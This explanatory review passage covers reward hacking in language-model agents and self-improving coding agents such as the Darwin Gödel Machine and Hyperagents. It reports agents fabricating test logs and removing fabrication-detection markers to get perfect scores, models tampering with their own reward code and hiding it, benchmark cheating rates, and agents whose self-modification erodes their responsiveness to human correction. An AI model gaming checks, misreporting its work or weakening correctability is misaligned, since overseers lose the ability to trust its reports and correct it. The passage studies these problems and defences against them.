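In the tomato task, the result depends on the quality of the world model. The agent should water tomatoes, which dry out at random, but stepping on a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. An agent that predicted only what it would see might expect standing on the bucket to produce many watered tomatoes. The screening worked only because the researchers supplied a world model that kept track of the real tomatoes even when the agent stood on the bucket. They compare this to a person in a virtual reality headset who still knows where they are.

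Language models can do badly on the same task without any such help. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and found that GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 for watering tomatoes but a true score of 3.41. The prompts did not explain the goal, which may account for some of the difference. In a boat-racing grid, telling one model to complete laps raised its true score from about −9 to 22, less than half of what a reasoning version of the model scored without the instruction. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the observed reward, the gap between observed and true scores widened, because the models settled on a behavior that earned reward before they found a safer one.

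Screening could make such a habit harder to correct. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated evaluator can entrench bad preferences, and that the method would not stop an agent from exploiting a flaw its reward model had already learned to reward. For example, a CoinRun agent that had learned to value the end wall might predict that learning from a coin elsewhere would lead it away from the wall, and discard the experience.

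## Self-improving agents scored by an outside evaluator

Many AI agents consist of a language model and a harness, the code and prompts that supply the model's instructions, tools and memory. In a self-improving agent of this kind, the model edits its own harness while its weights stay the same. An evaluator outside the harness scores each edited version on a set of tasks, and the versions that score well become the starting point for more edits. These agents test a change after making it, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to prove that a change was an improvement before making it.

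Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a self-improving coding agent that the company developed in 2025 with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) begins with a single agent and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. The parent edits a copy of its own code, for example by adding a better tool for viewing files.
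3. The evaluator scores the new version on programming tasks.
4. If the new version runs, it joins the archive with its score.

On SWE-bench, a test that uses real problems from software projects, the DGM's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. An agent developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also performed better when it ran on o3-mini, so the gains weren't specific to one language model.

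The archive keeps weak versions too, because they sometimes have strong descendants, but a version's score affects how often it becomes a parent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extend the DGM and draw parents at random, giving each version the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the version's score, m is the average of the top three scores, and n is the number of working offspring it already has. Suppose m is 0.5, and two versions without offspring score 0.5 and 0.3. Their weights are 0.50 and 0.12. If the weaker version finds a way to score 0.5 without getting better at the tasks, its weight roughly quadruples, and its offspring inherit the trick.

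### Markers inside the editable code

The DGM sometimes reported using tools when it had not. In one case it wrote a fake log of its code passing tests that it had never run. The log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated the code as tested.

Sakana AI tried to fix this by scoring the DGM on a new objective, with a higher score for fabricating less tool use. The scoring function detected fabrication using special markers that the researchers had added. The DGM often found real solutions, but it sometimes removed the markers despite instructions not to, and one version that did this got a perfect score.

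The DGM didn't change the scoring function, but it could edit the code containing the markers that the function relied on, so the function detected no invented tool use. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is input tampering, like covering a camera with a picture of a diamond. Running the scoring function on a separate machine would not have prevented this unless the researchers also collected the evidence somewhere the DGM could not edit, for instance by having the evaluator record every tool call itself. The researchers caught the problem because they had a record of every change to the code.

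In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let agents edit more of their own code than the DGM does. The DGM has a fixed, handwritten step that examines past results and selects what the agent should improve. In *Hyperagents*, a single program both solves tasks and proposes changes, and the agent can rewrite all of it. The agent cannot change the evaluator, the task data or the language model. In the main experiments, it also cannot change the rule for choosing parents.

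In one task, the agent wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, so it was designing another learner's objective while its own stayed fixed. The agent's score on new robot tasks rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Its accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 71%, although it started at 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format.

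In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Average performance was 0.428 when the system chose parents at random, 0.491 when agents could rewrite the rule, and 0.532 with the researchers' own fixed rule. These differences were not statistically significant, but the experiment showed no sign that agents performed worse when they could not change the rule.

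The agents never saw the final test tasks, so they could not copy the answers, but they could still learn tricks that worked only on the training tasks. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, measures how often this happens. In the study, agents could see one set of evaluations while they improved code, and the researchers then checked the result on a more realistic, hidden set. The visible score rose but the hidden one did not in 73.8% of attempts to speed up programs for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms.

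The proportion of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimization to 57.8% after 100. These cases need not all involve deliberate cheating, because some changes score well on the visible evaluations by chance, and a longer search finds more of them. Asking the agents to criticize their own work reduced the problem by 17 to 19 percentage points in some of the graphics tests. It had no consistent effect on the algorithm tests and sometimes made the problem worse.

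### An audit of five systems

In September 2026, *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* examined the published records of five systems. A language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, read the changes from each iteration and flagged any that compromised how the system ran, scored, selected or recorded its versions, such as replacing a recorded accuracy with a perfect score.

| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Findings still present in the final best agent |
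|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ADAS designs new agents, AFlow searches for better workflows, and ScientistOne carries out research. ScientistOne's agents edit the workspace for each task, but the system doesn't edit its own harness. In HyperAgents and the DGM, some problems that appeared in the first ten iterations remained after 80 to 100.

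Sakana AI's own review found that the DGM's changes focused solely on improving its coding ability. The audit's result was much less favourable, partly because it counts any change as tampering if it breaks at least one of seven requirements, such as keeping records complete and crediting results to the right version. The agent's intent doesn't matter, so an ordinary programming mistake could count as tampering.

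The auditor, Luna, also makes mistakes. To measure them, the researchers had a related model, GPT 5.6 Sol, plant pairs of edits in real changes. One edit in each pair was tampering, and the other was harmless but in the same place and with the same apparent purpose. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

A false-positive rate of 6.3% per edit can produce a much higher rate per iteration. If an iteration contained ten such harmless edits and Luna's errors were independent, Luna would flag at least one 48% of the time (1 − 0.937¹⁰). The real rate may be lower, because most real edits probably look less suspicious than the planted ones. Luna also misses about a quarter of planted tampering, which would make the flagged rates too low.

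The breakdown by type of tampering is even less reliable. The audit classifies 59% of the findings in HyperAgents as evaluation tampering, although Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator out of the agents' reach. The agents did write their own code for tracking scores and detecting bias, and the audit may have counted changes to that code. But in tests on planted tampering, Luna both found the edit and correctly identified its role only 40.2% of the time.

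The table does not show that agents tamper more when they can edit more. ADAS has the highest tampering rate even though the part that proposes its changes is fixed, whereas HyperAgents can rewrite that part. The systems also differ in their tasks, how long they ran and how much they change per iteration. Isolating the effect of editing rights would require running one system several times on the same tasks and varying only what it may edit.

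### Whether more capable models cheat more

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes the early experiment in which a language model occasionally changed its own reward function. The model trained on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. At first it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and later by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave it access to its own reward code, which they had never trained it to edit.

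The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of them. (Turner gives a lower figure for what appears to be the same experiment.) A model that hadn't been trained to cheat never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the first model not to flatter users made tampering much rarer but didn't eliminate it. The researchers had told the model that it was in training and given it a private place to plan, so the result showed only that such behaviour was possible.

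*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence for reward hacking in systems up to mid-2025 as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the studies, not the level of risk. The review found that nobody had confirmed that reward hacking would emerge under natural conditions.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on more realistic work, such as cleaning data and searching a company's logs for the cause of a fault. Each task had an honest solution, but models could also take shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or using information meant for the grader. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

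Ability did not predict cheating well. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 had the highest success rates, at 88.5% and 87.9%, but Opus never cheated on the standard tasks and o3 cheated 11.8% of the time. Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, but V3 was then trained mainly on examples and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. Their later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

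All 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the tasks. The rate rose from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. Thaman attributes this to cheating becoming more attractive as honest work gets harder. If so, a more capable model might cheat less on a given task because it can do the task honestly, but cheat more when people give it harder work.

Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate and cheated least on the harder versions, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. Stronger models have come out since and may behave differently.

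Even a low rate of cheating could matter in a self-improving agent, because it has many chances to cheat and builds on whatever scores well. If an agent cheated in 1.2% of its edits, the same as Opus 4.5's rate on the harder tasks, and each edit were independent, the chance that it would cheat at least once in 100 edits would be about 70%.

Thaman also tested a form of separation by checking the models' output more strictly, protecting files used in grading, limiting what the models could read and adding a few similar measures. Together, these cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Models may eventually find subtler ways to cheat, but the result suggests that many current evaluations leave out effective protections that are easy to add.

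### Changing how the agent learns

These protections keep an agent from interfering with its score, but the agent may still be able to change how it responds to that score. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that securing the reward is not enough for such an agent. They divide the agent into five parts: the concepts it can represent, its learning rule, its rule for accepting changes to itself, its memory and its reward. They say most safety work concentrates on the reward and the memory, leaving the other three parts exposed.

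In one example, an agent learns from both task reward and human correction, but as it modifies itself, it gradually gives less weight to correction. If each change halved that weight, ten changes would reduce it to about a thousandth of the original. The reward function would be the same and the agent might still do its job well, but people would find the agent almost impossible to correct.

Wang and colleagues call the ability to keep learning from correction "teachability". An agent might reduce its teachability deliberately, because corrections can lower the reward it expects. It might also lose teachability by accident, for instance by discarding a concept that did not help it earn reward but that people would later need to explain a mistake.

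Their supporting experiment is small. They trained a simple classifier either up to a fixed limit or well beyond it, and its accuracy was almost the same (91.7% and 91.5%, respectively). The improvement from a fixed set of corrections fell from 0.0050 to 0.0044, but the results varied by more than 0.003 in each case. The classifier also did not modify itself.

*Hyperagents* provides stronger evidence that an agent's current performance can be a poor guide to how well it will learn. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had improved themselves on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. These agents and the original, unimproved agent all started with a score of about 0. After 50 rounds, the improved agents had reached 0.630, while the original was still at 0. Transferring only the part that proposes changes gave almost the same improvement,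 0.620. The starting scores did not reveal that the agents had become better at learning, and a decline could go undetected in the same way.

Wang and colleagues accept that hard limits on an agent's actions are often the best immediate defence. But a limit only blocks the actions its designers thought of, and they may later need to teach the agent a new rule, so its willingness to learn still matters.

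Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, make the opposite assumption, that a fixed outside reward measures every version of the agent. They ask when it is safe to adopt a change that fixes some failures but might break things that used to work. Let Z be the current failure rate, L the contribution to average reward from tasks the agent was failing, and δ the largest average change allowed on tasks it was doing successfully. Then

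gain in average reward ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

For example, if Z is 0.4, L is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, the average reward rises by at least 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07. Cai and colleagues turn this lower bound into a test that a change must pass before the system adopts it, with allowances for measurement error. They prove that, with high probability, the guaranteed gains add up over many changes. The test doesn't depend on how the agent came up with a change, so even an agent that rewrites its own method of improvement cannot easily get a harmful change through.

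The test is very conservative. In an experiment on programming tasks, it accepted only 2 of 288 attempted changes, although later measurements suggested that 26% to 39% of the attempts met the target, depending on how the agent generated them.

The proof also assumes that the language model stays the same and that the agent cannot influence which tasks people give it. Most importantly, it guarantees improvement only in the reward the evaluator measures. To extend the guarantee to what the designer wants, Cai and colleagues assume that the measured reward is off by at most ε. A measured gain of 0.07 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.07 − 2ε, so if ε is 0.05, the agent could have become worse by up to 0.03. Tampering can make ε far larger. If a version of the DGM removed the markers and got a perfect score while its true score was 0, ε would be 1 and the guarantee would not rule out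 any loss.

Even with a perfect reward, the theory doesn't guarantee that the agent can keep improving. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which an agent makes one successful change, which raises its score, but can then no longer produce any change that meets the target. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument in a setting where the reward is fixed and nobody tampers with it.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a second test before the system adopts a change. The system would give the new version a fixed set of corrections and reject that version if it no longer learned enough from them. They stress that the agent must not be able to edit this test either, or it could weaken it. An archive like the DGM's is a simpler backup. If a version stops learning, the designers can return to an earlier one that still could, as long as the agent hasn't been able to edit the archive.
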